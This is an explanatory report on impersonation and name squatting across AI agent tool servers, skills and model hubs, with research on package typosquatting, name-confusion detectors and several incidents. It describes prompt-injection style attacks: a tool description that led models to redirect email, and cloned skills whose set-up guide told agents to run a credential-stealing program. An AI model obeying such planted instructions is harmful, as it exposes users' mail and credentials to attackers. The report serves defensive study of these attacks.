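# Impersonation and Name Squatting in AI Agent Tools, Models and Identities

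## Names, publishers and how a fake passes for the real thing

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software, for example by reading files, querying a database or sending a message. Developers usually take some of an agent's tools from registries, which are public catalogues where people and programs find or install software, tools, skills or models by name. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) found that registries put almost no limits on names beyond a permitted set of characters and a ban on duplicates. A stranger can therefore publish an item under a name close to a famous one and wait for someone to install it. The result is an impostor, an item or agent that is presented as another party's without that party's authority.

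The problem is older than agents, and *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) dates it in ordinary software registries to at least 2016. With agents, a model may now pick the name instead of a person, and there is much more traffic. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the development kits for one tool standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), recently passed 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year.

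### One request, from words to running code

Suppose a user types "add a tool that sends email" into a desktop assistant. The assistant is a host, the application that runs the model, connects it to tools and carries out its tool calls. The tool will probably come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol.

The request doesn't name a tool, so the name has to come from somewhere else. The user may copy it from a tutorial or find it in a registry, or the model may suggest it, perhaps from something in its training data or perhaps only because the name sounds right for such a tool.

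The next step is to look the server up in a registry. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes two kinds of registry for MCP servers. Some, such as the JavaScript registry npm, hold the server's files. Others, such as mcp.so, hold only an index entry with a name, a description and a link, nearly always to the code-hosting site GitHub. A user of an index therefore depends on the index for the description and on GitHub for the account behind the link, and the two can stop matching when a developer renames or deletes an account. In September 2025 the protocol's maintainers opened their own catalogue, which they presented as a single source of truth for public servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). GitHub runs another, which offers one-click installation from a code editor and ranks servers by stars and community activity, measures of popularity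 that are at best weak evidence of who made a server.

Installing a server that runs on the user's own computer mostly means adding an entry to the host's configuration file. In the example from the Model Context Protocol project's guide to local servers, the entry has a friendly name, which the host displays, and a package name, which a launcher program looks up on npm. Another option confirms the installation automatically. The friendly name doesn't have to match the package, so a user who later sees "email" in the list of servers is reading a label chosen by whoever wrote the entry. For a remote server, the entry needs only a web address. Anthropic also ships copies of some servers inside its Claude Desktop app, and these are installed without a public look-up.

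When the host restarts, it launches the server and requests a list of its tools. It adds their names, descriptions and parameters to one list covering all connected servers, and sends that list to the model along with the conversation. If the user asks for a message to be sent to a colleague, the model uses the descriptions to pick a tool, fills in the recipient and the text, and returns its choice to the host, which makes the call. Duplicate names can still cause errors at this stage. Li and Gao connected two servers that each offered a tool called send_email to Cursor, a coding editor. Cursor ran the tool from whichever server came first in the configuration file, even when the model had picked the other one, so the wrong program got the call without any mistake by the user or the model. Cursor's makers acknowledged the behaviour and classed it as a functional issue.

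A local server now runs with the user's own account permissions, so it can do anything to the user's files that the user could do. Remote servers can inherit permissions too. According to Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*, each Salesforce tool call has the access rights of the person who authorised the connection. The Model Context Protocol architecture makes the host responsible for consent. By default, the hosts that Li and Gao examined ask the user to confirm each tool call, but they also offer an auto-run mode that skips confirmation. For each call, the host displays the tool's name, parameters and result, but not its publisher, meaning the person or organisation that controls an account and releases items under it. A local server is also already running before the first confirmation appears.

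A user's approval also often stays in effect after the approved item has changed. If the configuration entry specifies the latest version, the launcher fetches the publisher's newest release whenever it runs. Users can notice such changes by pinning the item, which means fixing it to one exact version or content hash (a short value computed from the item's bytes).

The same request could have led the agent to a skill instead, which is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent chooses one. At startup it loads only the name and description of each installed skill. The model then judges from the description whether a skill fits the request, reads the full instructions if it does, and may run the scripts. The skill's author writes the description, and nothing checks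 that it matches the rest of the folder. The user approves a skill once, at installation, and that approval still applies if someone later changes the contents, because it is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version.

A user who wanted a model that sorts incoming mail would search a model hub, a registry of trained models such as Hugging Face. Names there have two parts, as in google-bert/bert-base-uncased, and the part before the slash is the namespace, which stands for the publisher. PyPI, the main Python registry, uses one-part names without a publisher, while npm allows both forms. A namespace helps only people who already know the right one. Jiang and colleagues' detector flagged as suspicious a copy of a Llama model under "facebook-llama" instead of "meta-llama". Many careful people would accept that name because Meta used to be called Facebook.

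### Four ways to occupy a name

Typosquatting is registering a likely misspelling of a known name, such as "lodsh" for the JavaScript library lodash. It depends on users mistyping the name or copying the misspelling from a tutorial.

In affix-squatting, someone registers a known name with a plausible prefix or suffix added, so the technique doesn't depend on anyone mistyping the name. Li and Gao give the schematic example of "package-mcp-server" beside a genuine "package-mcp". Developers habitually add such endings to mark a package as an MCP server, but there is no standard for them, so both names look equally normal. Older writing on package registries calls this combosquatting.

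In slopsquatting, someone registers a name that language models invent and recommend. A model might answer a question about sending mail from a spreadsheet by recommending a package that nobody ever wrote. The first person to publish under that name can then get their own package installed by everyone who follows the advice. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a less direct version, in which a skill's scripts call for a package that does not exist until an attacker claims the name. This is an unusual kind of impersonation because there may be no genuine item to imitate, and the trust comes entirely from the recommendation.

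Namespace reuse is claiming a publisher name that its first owner deleted or gave up, while others still refer to it. For example, a developer called "alice" might rename her account while an index still lists her old mail server under "alice". A stranger who takes the old account name can then change what the link leads to, and the fake publisher name is identical to the real one. Li and Gao note that GitHub frees the names of deleted accounts after 90 days.

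### Why a spelling check catches so few of them

The obvious defence is to measure edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one name into another, and flag any name within one or two edits of a popular one. This would catch crossenv, a malicious package that npm removed in August 2017, because it differs from the popular cross-env only by a missing hyphen. It would miss a name that adds "-server" to a popular one, because that takes seven insertions.

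Raising the limit to seven does not fix the filter, because any two names of seven characters or fewer are within seven edits of each other. The filter would flag every short name in the registry as a suspected copy of every other. It also cannot detect namespace reuse, where the edit distance is zero because the reused name is identical to the original. A slopsquatted name may have no original to compare it with.

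Recorded attacks fit this arithmetic. When the investment firm IQT separated misspellings from other confusing names in attacks on PyPI, the other names were one to 13 edits from their targets. In *Beyond Typos*, Sonatype classed 91% of the malicious packages in its dataset as naming variants, such as added prefixes and suffixes, and 9% as typosquats. Those shares depend on what Sonatype looked for and how it sorted the names, so the fact that variants outnumber typosquats matters more than the exact figures. In *Beyond Typosquatting*, Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023) sorted more than 1,200 documented attacks into 13 kinds of confusion, including reordered words and changed hyphens. They concede that a series of edits can turn any name into any other, but find that description unhelpful, and they use the one-edit category only for names that no more specific category explains.

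Checking for similar names can also flag harmless packages. deps.dev's *Finding similar package names*, which introduces a similarity feature on a site for looking up open-source packages, cautions that a resemblance can be coincidence. A similar name can even help users. In 2011 a Ruby developer registered "bundle", a likely typo for the tool "bundler", and made the package do nothing except fetch bundler. It has been downloaded 8 million times.

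### Four questions inside "is it real?"

A name like "bundle" shows why "is this the real one?" is a poor question. That question combines four others, which are who published the item (origin), whether it is what the user approved before (continuity), whether it is the one the user meant (reference), and whether it is safe (conduct). Answering one may not settle the others. The table applies all four to three awkward cases, with "Acme" standing for an imaginary mail company.

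| Case | Origin | Continuity | Reference | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer's honest, unofficial port of Acme's mail tool | The volunteer, who says so | Nothing to compare at first installation | Yes for "an email tool", no for "Acme's own tool" | Unknown until someone checks |
| Acme's genuine tool, after a thief takes over Acme's account | The right account, the wrong person | No, though an honest update changes the contents too | Yes | No, once the thief releases something |
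| A fork (a separately developed copy) with a similar name | A different publisher, openly | No, if the user had approved the original | Depends on whether the user wanted the original or its successor | Unknown until someone checks |

The volunteer's port is not an impostor, because it does not claim to be Acme's. A warning that it "does not come from Acme" would be true but irrelevant to a user who only wanted to send email. The port would become an impostor if its author put Acme's name in the publisher field, even if the code stayed the same.

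Checking the origin of a release doesn't expose a thief who publishes from Acme's stolen account, because the release really did come from that account. A signature, a cryptographic value showing that the holder of a certain key approved exactly these bytes, doesn't help either if the thief also has the key. Pinning helps for a while by keeping the user on the old version, but when the user updates, the thief's release looks like any other.

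Of the three, forks make it hardest to tell which project a name refers to. The original may be abandoned and the fork now widely recommended, or the fork may be a weekend experiment. Neupane and colleagues point out that copies of packages often lag behind the original in security fixes, so even a fork made in good faith can leave its users exposed.

A suspicious name is weaker evidence of malicious conduct than one might expect. Jiang and colleagues took a random sample of packages with confusing names that earlier analysis had not flagged as malware, and examined the 601 that were still online. They judged 464 benign and believed the other 137 were intended for later attacks. Because those 137 contained no known malware, the researchers relied on their reading of descriptions, maintainers and version histories. Of 240 confirmed attacks on npm, 32 involved packages that became malicious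 only five or more days after release, so a package that passes inspection today can fail next week. A registry also cannot settle the question permanently at publication. In its post on crossenv, npm compared deciding whether a package is malicious to the halting problem, which no program can solve in general.

Trying an item out does not show whether it is the one the user meant to get. The security vendor Snyk notes that crossenv did everything cross-env does and also stole credentials, so a developer who tested it would have found that it worked.

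Whoever adds the item must therefore check, when adding it, that it is the one intended. SLSA (2024), a project that sets standards for software supply chains, suggests showing developers facts such as download counts and asking them to confirm that this is the package they intended. It also acknowledges that this does not scale and that tired or hurried people will misread the screen. An agent adding the item does not get tired, but in the email example it has only one short sentence to indicate what the user intended.

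### Where impersonation stops

Malicious tool descriptions are often discussed alongside impersonation, but they can occur without it. Li and Gao built a tool that added two numbers, under its own name, and put an instruction in its description to send emails to a different recipient. In most of their settings on three of the four hosts, the model followed that instruction when it used another server's genuine email tool. The adding tool never ran. It was not presented as anyone else's, so checking its publisher would have found nothing false. Impersonation can also occur without a malicious description, because an impostor's tool descriptions can be completely accurate.

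The other is the compromise of a genuine publisher, as in the case of Acme's stolen account. CNCF's *HackTask*, an entry on crossenv and related packages from a foundation for cloud software, states that typosquatting requires no compromise of any infrastructure. The squatter has to deceive someone for each installation, whereas a thief with a publisher's account can send malicious code as a routine update to people who chose the genuine software months ago. Tools that look for confusing names can't detect this, and Jiang and colleagues explicitly exclude such takeovers from their detector's scope.

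Namespace reuse, in which someone claims an abandoned namespace, has features of both hijacking and impersonation. Li and colleagues class it as hijacking, alongside account theft, and it feels the same to the victim because a link that used to work now leads to a stranger's code. But it belongs with impersonation, because the first owner gave the name up and the newcomer holds it legitimately under the registry's rules, while exploiting references that other people forgot to remove. The difference also matters in practice, because a publisher whose account was stolen can ask for it back, whereas the former owner of an abandoned name may not know that anyone still refers to it.

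## What studies of software package registries found

Most of the evidence on confusing names comes from ordinary software registries, where researchers have run one large field experiment, catalogued malicious packages after their discovery, and built several detectors.

### The 2016 field experiment

For his bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher tested whether anyone would install packages with misspelled names. Between November 2015 and January 2016, he uploaded harmless ones to PyPI, npm and the Ruby registry RubyGems. He used 214 names, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. An algorithm produced 166 of them by generating every possible typo of two names, and Tschacher chose the rest by guessing likely misspellings.

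Each package carried a small program that ran during installation, sent basic facts about the machine to a university server, and told the user that this was probably the wrong package. The server received 45,334 reports from 17,289 internet addresses. Tschacher's main explanation for the gap, quoted in *Typosquatting Package Managers* (2016), is that Python's installer ran the program twice per installation. The number of addresses is therefore the better estimate of how many machines ran his code, although several machines can share one address.

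PyPI accounted for 15,221 of the addresses, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525, according to Edge's *Typosquatting in package repositories* (2016). Edge reports that 43% of the installations had administrator rights, while Help Net Security reports about half. On either figure, an attacker could have taken full control of several thousand machines. Hardly anyone visited the web page that explained the experiment, so most of the people affected probably never noticed.

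The program also searched the command histories on some machines for other wrong package names that people had tried, until PyPI's operators asked Tschacher to remove that part. Many were names of modules that already come with Python, names of well-known tools that were never in the registry, or shortened names of real packages, rather than misspellings. Tschacher used some of these names in the second phase of the experiment, where they worked well. LWN reports that in 2017 PyPI began blocking new packages named after Python's built-in modules.

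The experiment showed that the attack would work, but Tschacher found no malicious packages of this kind when he looked for them. He found only a few packages whose authors had registered a typo to warn people about it. His total can't be turned into an error rate, because there is no count of correct installations to compare it with. None of the people whose machines ran the program had agreed to take part. Tschacher argued that only running code on real machines could demonstrate the danger.

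### Catalogues of real attacks

In *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), Ohm and colleagues manually analysed 174 malicious packages used in real attacks on the same three registries. Almost 64% of these packages relied on typosquatting, according to a summary by Neupane and colleagues, who published their own catalogue of 1,232 attacks in 2023.

Attackers' naming methods looked different in the larger catalogue, where 82% of the attacks used something other than a one-character typo. To classify the attacks, five researchers labelled the same samples independently, compared their answers and revised the categories until they agreed almost perfectly.

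That 82% falls to 43% without a single RubyGems campaign, in which one uploader mass-produced 722 names by altering hyphens and underscores. Seven campaigns together account for 1,077 of the 1,232 packages, so percentages in catalogues like this one mostly reflect the habits of a few prolific uploaders, and one more large campaign could change them again. Most of the entries also come from security vendors. Neupane and colleagues acknowledge that some vendors may have an interest in presenting unrelated attacks as name confusion, so they checked the incident descriptions by hand.

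The same team tested which names confuse people. They ran their rules over the npm registry, sampled the matching pairs, and asked 64 people with programming experience how likely they were to mistype or misremember one name as the other, on a scale from 1 to 6. They counted a pair as potentially confusing if at least two of its three raters gave it a 4 or more. Of the pairs with reordered words, 79% met that standard, compared with 44% of those with added prefixes or suffixes and 31% of those with synonyms. No synonym pair got a 5 or 6 from all three raters.

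### Dependency confusion

In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan published an attack called dependency confusion, which uses the exact name of a company's internal package instead of a lookalike. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry and set up their package managers to search a public registry as well. If a stranger publishes a package on the public registry under the same name as an internal one, the package manager may install the stranger's. *Slopsquatting Meets Dependency Confusion* (2025) reports that Birsan got into more than 35 large companies this way, including Apple and Microsoft, and earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw.

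In dependency confusion, the developer types the right name, so a spelling check can't catch the problem. The failure is in the order in which the software consults its registries. SLSA traces both dependency confusion and typosquatting to the fact that many package managers identify a package by its name alone. A public registry can check for typosquatting by comparing a new name with the popular names it already holds, but it can't see the names in a company's private registry. To prevent dependency confusion, the company has to specify which registry each of its packages comes from.

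### Detectors, from spelling to meaning

Early detectors compared spellings. In *Typosquatting and Combosquatting Attacks on the Python Ecosystem*, Vu, Pashchenko and colleagues used edit distance to find PyPI names that differed only slightly from others. Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues (2020) started from the same measure but gave it up. In *SpellBound*, and then in *Defending Against Package Typosquatting*, where their tool is called TypoGard, they set out to flag only names that a person might plausibly confuse. One of their examples is js-sxa3, one of 25 malicious imitations of the package js-sha3 that npm removed in October 2019. It is one edit from the original, but people are unlikely to type it by mistake because "x" and "h" are far apart on the keyboard. A detector that flagged every name one edit away from another would mostly produce false alarms.

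TypoGard checks for six patterns from past attacks, such as doubled letters, swapped words and characters that look alike. It runs when a developer tries to install a package. If the package has fewer than 15,000 weekly downloads and one of these patterns links its name to that of a package above that threshold, TypoGard suggests the popular package and prompts the developer for confirmation.

Taylor and colleagues report that TypoGard caught 88.1% of known attacks in their tests overall and 99.4% of those on RubyGems. They take the RubyGems result as a sign that the method works on registries it was not designed for, but it is probably weaker evidence than they suggest. All 725 RubyGems cases came from the security firm ReversingLabs, which was also the source for the hyphen-and-underscore campaign in Neupane and colleagues' catalogue. If these are the same packages, as seems very likely,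 the RubyGems test shows only that TypoGard can detect one trick that a single uploader used repeatedly.

Neupane and colleagues built Typomind, one of a later generation of detectors that also compare the meanings of names. It uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, so it can match names that have similar meanings but few letters in common. It also raised many false alarms, as detectors that look only at names tend to do.

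### Why most lookalikes are harmless

Neupane and colleagues ran their rules on npm and flagged 210,741 packages. Databases of known malware contained 168 of these (0.08%), compared with 0.027% of a control group of unflagged packages. Packages with confusing names were therefore about three times as likely to be known malware, but only about one in 1,250 of them was. The databases only list malware that someone has already caught, so the true share is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to justify blocking a package for its name alone.

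TypoGard's designers point out that even an extremely accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms when there are only a few hundred attacks among more than a million packages. They therefore chose to limit the number of warnings, and estimate that a developer would see one warning in every 200 to 2,000 installations, depending on the registry.

Harmless lookalikes are common partly because developers build names from a small stock of words. Neupane and colleagues split 1.9 million package names into their parts and found that a very small share of the parts, such as "js" and "html", appears in a great many names. Popular packages often resemble each other for the same reason. Other lookalikes are copies that people made for their own use, or defensive registrations, in which someone registers a likely typo so that an attacker can't.

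Even a defensive registration can do damage. The npm package "loadsh" was an exact copy of one version of the popular library lodash. It contained no malicious code, and Neupane and colleagues describe it as an attempt to stop an attacker from taking the name. But nobody updated it, so it kept a security flaw that lodash had since fixed. Taylor and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of packages that used loadsh, and the three who replied had all meant to use lodash. Many of the affected packages had contained the wrong library for over a year.

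### Metadata, model hubs and package contents

Because names alone give so many false alarms, Jiang and colleagues added a second stage to their detector, ConfuGuard. After it finds a suspicious name, it checks the package's metadata, such as the description, maintainers and version history, for signs that the package is harmless. For example, a package whose stated purpose differs greatly from the original's is less likely to be an imitation, and one that shares a maintainer with the original is probably a legitimate extension. A language model makes some of these judgements.

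ConfuGuard also covers registries with publisher names, including Hugging Face. Tschacher's thesis had recommended such names as a defence because a stranger can't register a misspelled package inside someone else's namespace (quoted in Boggiano, 2016, *Typo Squatting and Packagist*). But a stranger can imitate the namespace itself, as with "facebook-llama". ConfuGuard also flagged a model under "TheBlock", a near copy of the well-known publisher "TheBloke", whose genuine model had 92,000 downloads a month. To catch such cases, the detector compares publisher and item names separately. When it compared whole names, it tended to flag similar packages from one publisher as imitations of each other.

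An earlier draft of the ConfuGuard paper reported that the metadata check cut false positives from 77% to 13%, while the current version reports a drop from 80% to 28%. The 77% was the benign share of a sample of 601 packages that the researchers checked by hand. On the newer figures, the check still removes most false alarms but leaves about twice as many as the draft reported.

A security company uses ConfuGuard in production. The company's analysts had confirmed 301 attacks after three months and 630 by the time of the current version. "Attack" has a broad meaning here, since only 63 of the first 301 contained malware and another 230 were packages the analysts believed someone was holding for later use. One of the company's customers complained that a false alarm about its package had harmed its reputation, and the company responded by creating a list of customers to exempt.

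Metadata is also easy to fake, because the uploader writes most of it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuard*, therefore also compare the contents of the two packages, including size, files, dependencies and code. They retested the older detectors on 2,337 packages that analysts had sorted by hand, 633 of which were confusion attacks or suspected ones. Typomind found 31% of the 633, ConfuGuard 53% and AgentGuard 64%, or about 405. AgentGuard also raised roughly 240 false alarms. On a second set, mostly publicly documented attacks, it caught 92% with very few false alarms. The first set is closer to what a registry would face, since publicly documented attacks tend to be the obvious ones.

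These comparisons come from the makers of the newest tool, who chose its alarm threshold on the same data. Jiang and colleagues had reported much better results for ConfuGuard on an earlier version of the first set, where it found 91% of active attacks and 82% of the suspected sleepers. AgentGuard also assumes that an impostor's code will differ noticeably from the original's, but there are known exceptions. One Java package that ConfuGuard caught looked identical to its target at first glance, apart from added code that stole the user's credentials.

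### When a machine mishears the name

In all of these studies a person typed, copied or remembered the name. In an earlier case, involving Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, a machine got the name wrong. Users open Alexa's voice apps, called "skills", by saying their names, which the assistant must convert to text to find the right skill. Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed that speech recognition makes systematic errors in this step, which could send users to a skill under an attacker's control even if they pronounced the name correctly. The researchers called this skill squatting.

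Systematic errors are more useful to an attacker than human typos. People mistype names in many different ways, so Tschacher needed a long list of names to catch a small share of the mistakes. A speech recogniser that mishears a word tends to mishear it for many users, and anyone with access to the assistant can find the error by testing. Invented package names are predictable in the same way when a model repeats them. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) treats slopsquatting as a variant of the older attacks on package names.

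A later study by Lentzsch and colleagues examined 90,194 Alexa skills and Amazon's process for approving them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that the vetting was weak and that developers could choose arbitrary names and change the software behind a skill after Amazon had approved it. A user who reached the wrong skill therefore couldn't rely on Amazon's approval for protection.

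### What carries over to agents

Veracode's *A PyPI Typosquatting Campaign Post Mortem* describes a campaign, discovered by the security firm Phylum, in which a single unsophisticated attacker registered about 900 imitations of forty popular packages. The campaign lasted two days but took only about an hour of actual work, by the vendor's estimate. When names are free, an attacker loses little if nearly all of them fail. Much the same is true of agent registries unless the operator charges for names, limits them or reviews them.

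Weak checks on publishers also carry over to agent tools, and they have persisted through a decade of research on the problem. Marin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Public Serverless Repositories*, found that many catalogues of ready-made cloud software let anyone upload after a simple registration. When Neupane and colleagues reported the confusing package names they had found to npm, the staff replied that its terms did not forbid confusing content and directed them to the form for reporting malware. Koc and colleagues, who work at Nvidia and at the foundation behind the skill registry ClawHub, argue that extension marketplaces repeatedly outgrow their safeguards and that agent skills have inherited the problem.

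The findings about which deceptive names work apply much less well to AI agents, because they describe people's mistakes. Keyboard slips, which much of TypoGard is designed to catch, should matter less when a model produces the name. Synonyms may matter more. Programmers rarely confused them in Neupane and colleagues' survey, but an agent that picks tools by the meaning of their descriptions could match a synonym as readily as the original. None of these studies tested that, so a detector tuned to human confusion could flag the wrong names.

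An agent may also handle warnings better than a person. TypoGard was designed to give few warnings because developers who see too many stop reading them. An agent could investigate every warning by comparing publishers, histories and source code, which would make it practical to use a more sensitive detector that raises more false alarms. This would only help if the agent investigated well and its host required it to investigate.

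Agent skills differ from software packages most in their payload. Tschacher's first recommendation was to stop packages from running code during installation, and AgentGuard looks for impostors partly by comparing code. Both make sense for software packages, but only about 10% of the 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' ClawHub dataset included any code files. The rest were mainly written instructions, which take effect when a model reads them. Two such skills can have the same size, files and dependencies but differ in one sentence that tells the agent where to send the user's data.

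## Reported cases: fake tool servers, models and skills

Since September 2025, security companies have reported tool servers, models and skills that impersonated genuine ones. In three of the five best-documented cases, the fake also worked like the original, so a user who tried it would have noticed nothing wrong.

### Postmark-mcp, a copied tool server

Companies use Postmark to send email from their own software. Postmark maintains an MCP server as a public project on GitHub, but said in a statement that it had never published that server on npm. The name postmark-mcp was therefore free there, and in September 2025 an outside developer took it and uploaded a copy of Postmark's code.

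The copy had the same name as the original, and its publisher looked respectable. Koi, the security vendor that discovered the fake, describes him as a software engineer who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. The Hacker News counts 31 other packages that he maintained. To learn that he had nothing to do with Postmark, a user would have had to look for the package in Postmark's own documentation and notice that it wasn't there.

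By Koi's count, the first fifteen versions worked exactly like the original. The next one, 1.0.16, added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The agent received no sign of this, since each message went out as requested and the tool reported success. Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour, and the company's researchers then examined the code. When they asked the developer for an explanation, he didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies that people had already installed kept forwarding their mail.

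The package was harmless for about two days. According to The Hacker News, the developer first uploaded it on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version on 17 September. Koi presents the case as an example of a tool that can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, but these dates rule that out for this package.

The malicious release came only two days after the first upload. Postmark wrote that the attacker "built trust over 15 versions", but anyone can publish fifteen versions in two days, and a version number like 1.0.16 can make a new package look established. A user who checked the dates would have seen that the package was brand new. Koi wondered what had made an honest developer change his mind, perhaps money trouble or a tempting offer, but given the timing, it seems at least as likely that he had planned it from the start.

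Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, counted these as about 300 organisations, and multiplied by 10 to 50 emails a day for each. Koi called this a guess, although elsewhere in the same post it treated all 1,500 weekly downloads as compromised. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, so the weekly figure is nearly the package's all-time total. That total is the most reliable measure of reach available, but some of the downloads may have been of clean versions, and one organisation can download a package many times. The number of people whose email leaked is unknown.

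### The fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a freely downloadable model that finds and removes personal information in text. Early the next month, a model with the same name appeared on Hugging Face under the publisher name "Open-OSS", which a hurried reader could take for OpenAI's open-source branch. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls this typosquatting, although the model's name was spelled correctly and only the namespace was wrong.

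The attackers had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The fake's instructions differed from the original's only in telling users to download the whole repository and run a start-up file. The fake was also at the top of Hugging Face's list of trending repositories.

That file launched a program that displayed fake training output as a distraction and then, on Windows, installed an infostealer, malware that collects saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and similar data. On macOS and Linux, the hidden step failed silently. The program fetched its instructions from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change what it installed without touching the repository, even if a user had pinned the repository to one version.

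HiddenLayer, an AI security specialist, identified the malicious code on 7 May 2026, and Hugging Face removed the repository after confirming that it broke the site's terms. The researchers then found six more repositories with a nearly identical program. Another account had uploaded all six on 24 April, using names borrowed from well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. One of the attackers' servers had also served malware connected to an earlier campaign on npm. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers attribute the malware in that npm campaign to a single Chinese hacking group. A shared server is weak evidence of who was responsible, and HiddenLayer says only "possibly linked".

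The repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Its evidence on the likes is strong. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and digits, leaving only ten that fit neither pattern. HiddenLayer published no such breakdown for the downloads, and heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* attributes only part of them to the attackers' automation. It is reasonable to infer from the fake likes that the attackers inflated the downloads too, but nobody has shown by how much.

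A genuine download could infect a user only if they were on Windows and ran one of the malicious files. The number of people who met both conditions could be anywhere from a few dozen to many thousands, and the public figures don't narrow that range.

### ClawHavoc and the competing counts

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's computer, and ClawHub is the registry where its users find skills. In early February 2026, Koi (2026) reported that it had examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

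Few of the 335 skills imitated a specific existing skill. Koi counted 29 that used misspellings or variants of ClawHub's own name, and others used the names of Google Workspace, Yahoo Finance or the cryptocurrency wallet Phantom. Many had names that described a useful tool, such as a YouTube video summariser, often followed by a few random characters. These weren't strictly impostors, because they weren't presented as anyone else's work. A check for lookalike names would therefore have missed a good part of ClawHavoc, although most reports treat it as one big case of impersonation.

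The skills had professional-looking documentation that listed a helper program as a prerequisite. In Koi's example, the impersonation was in the helper's name, which suggested that it belonged to OpenClaw, rather than in the skill's name. The helper was malware, either a commercially sold infostealer on Macs or a program on Windows that could also record keystrokes. Trend Micro, which investigated the same kind of campaign, describes the agent as a trusted go-between that passed the fake requirement on to its user, who still had to be fooled. A dialogue box then prompted the user for their password.

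Koi wrote its post in the voice of an OpenClaw bot called Alex, which reportedly asked what was in the skills it was installing. A human researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked every finding. Koi published the names of all 341 skills, so outsiders could check the count, although its categories add up to 345.

Several other figures for ClawHub soon circulated. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an early estimate by the security firm Bitdefender. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reported almost 400 fake trading skills, and Paubox gives the count as 386.

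| Who counted | When | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Early February 2026 | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| Koi | 16 February 2026 | 824 | More than 10,700 | About 8% |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Early February 2026 | Not given | A selection from the first weeks | About 17% |
| Researchers cited by Paubox | Early 2026 | 386 | Not given | Not given |

Koi's two totals are consistent, because the registry nearly quadrupled in size between the two counts. The number of malicious skills more than doubled, while their share of the registry fell by about a third. The second total covers everything Koi considered malicious, not only ClawHavoc. The 386 overlap with Koi's 341, so the two figures can't be added together. Paubox reports that all 386 used one control server, and its address matches the one Koi found behind the Mac malware.

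A higher figure of 1,184 malicious skills has also circulated. It matches neither of Koi's totals, and without a date and the number of skills examined, it can't be used to calculate a share or show growth. The best figure for the first days of February is 341 of 2,857, because it covers the whole registry and comes with a list of names. The best figure for the middle of the month is 824 of about 10,700.

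These are all counts of skills, and there is very little evidence of how many people were affected. Paubox reports nearly 7,000 downloads of one prolific uploader's skills, but a user who downloaded a skill and ignored its prerequisites would not have installed the malware.

ClawHub introduced automated screening after the February reports, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available for download in the months up to May 2026. Two of them used the same fake prerequisite as the earlier campaign, with a new server and different malware. OpenClaw removed all five and banned the accounts.

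### The Paperclip clones, clean for six days

On 2 July 2026 someone copied the entire public project of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation whose name was the real publisher's with a prefix added. The copy included the project's skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened next almost day by day.

By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel, and were already being installed. The files were still identical to the originals, so inspecting them would have revealed nothing. On 11 July the attacker added a set-up guide to seven folders. The guide told the agent that the only supported way to install Paperclip was through the attacker's copy, warned against using the genuine package, and instructed the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server.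 That program searched the computer for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent them to the attacker.

The main file of each skill still described ordinary work. It directed the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing, and some skills pointed to another skill that contained the guide. A reviewer who read only the main file would have approved the skill. Hiding instructions in a secondary file is more practical in skills than in ordinary packages, because agents are supposed to load a skill's files one at a time, as needed.

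Zenity Labs found the clones late on 1 August, while running a large batch of skills in an isolated test environment before a conference talk. The tests recorded the theft program collecting credentials. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

The same attacker also published two Python packages with the same kind of credential theft, so the two registries can be compared directly. Outside researchers caught the first package on PyPI in under two hours and the second within one hour. The skills stayed up on skills.sh for three weeks after turning malicious, and were on its trending list for part of that time. PyPI has had a decade of attacks like these, and many outsiders watch its new releases. The delay on skills.sh was probably due more to how few people were looking than to how well the attacker hid.

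The skills described in The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* were clean for only six days before they turned malicious. On the day of the change, the six skills on the trending list showed 46,600 installations in total, compared with more than 1.7 million by the beginning of August. If the counters are accurate, most installations came after the change, and the trending list probably helped the attackers more than the clean start did. The article instead explains the attack by the attackers' patience in waiting for downloads to pile up.

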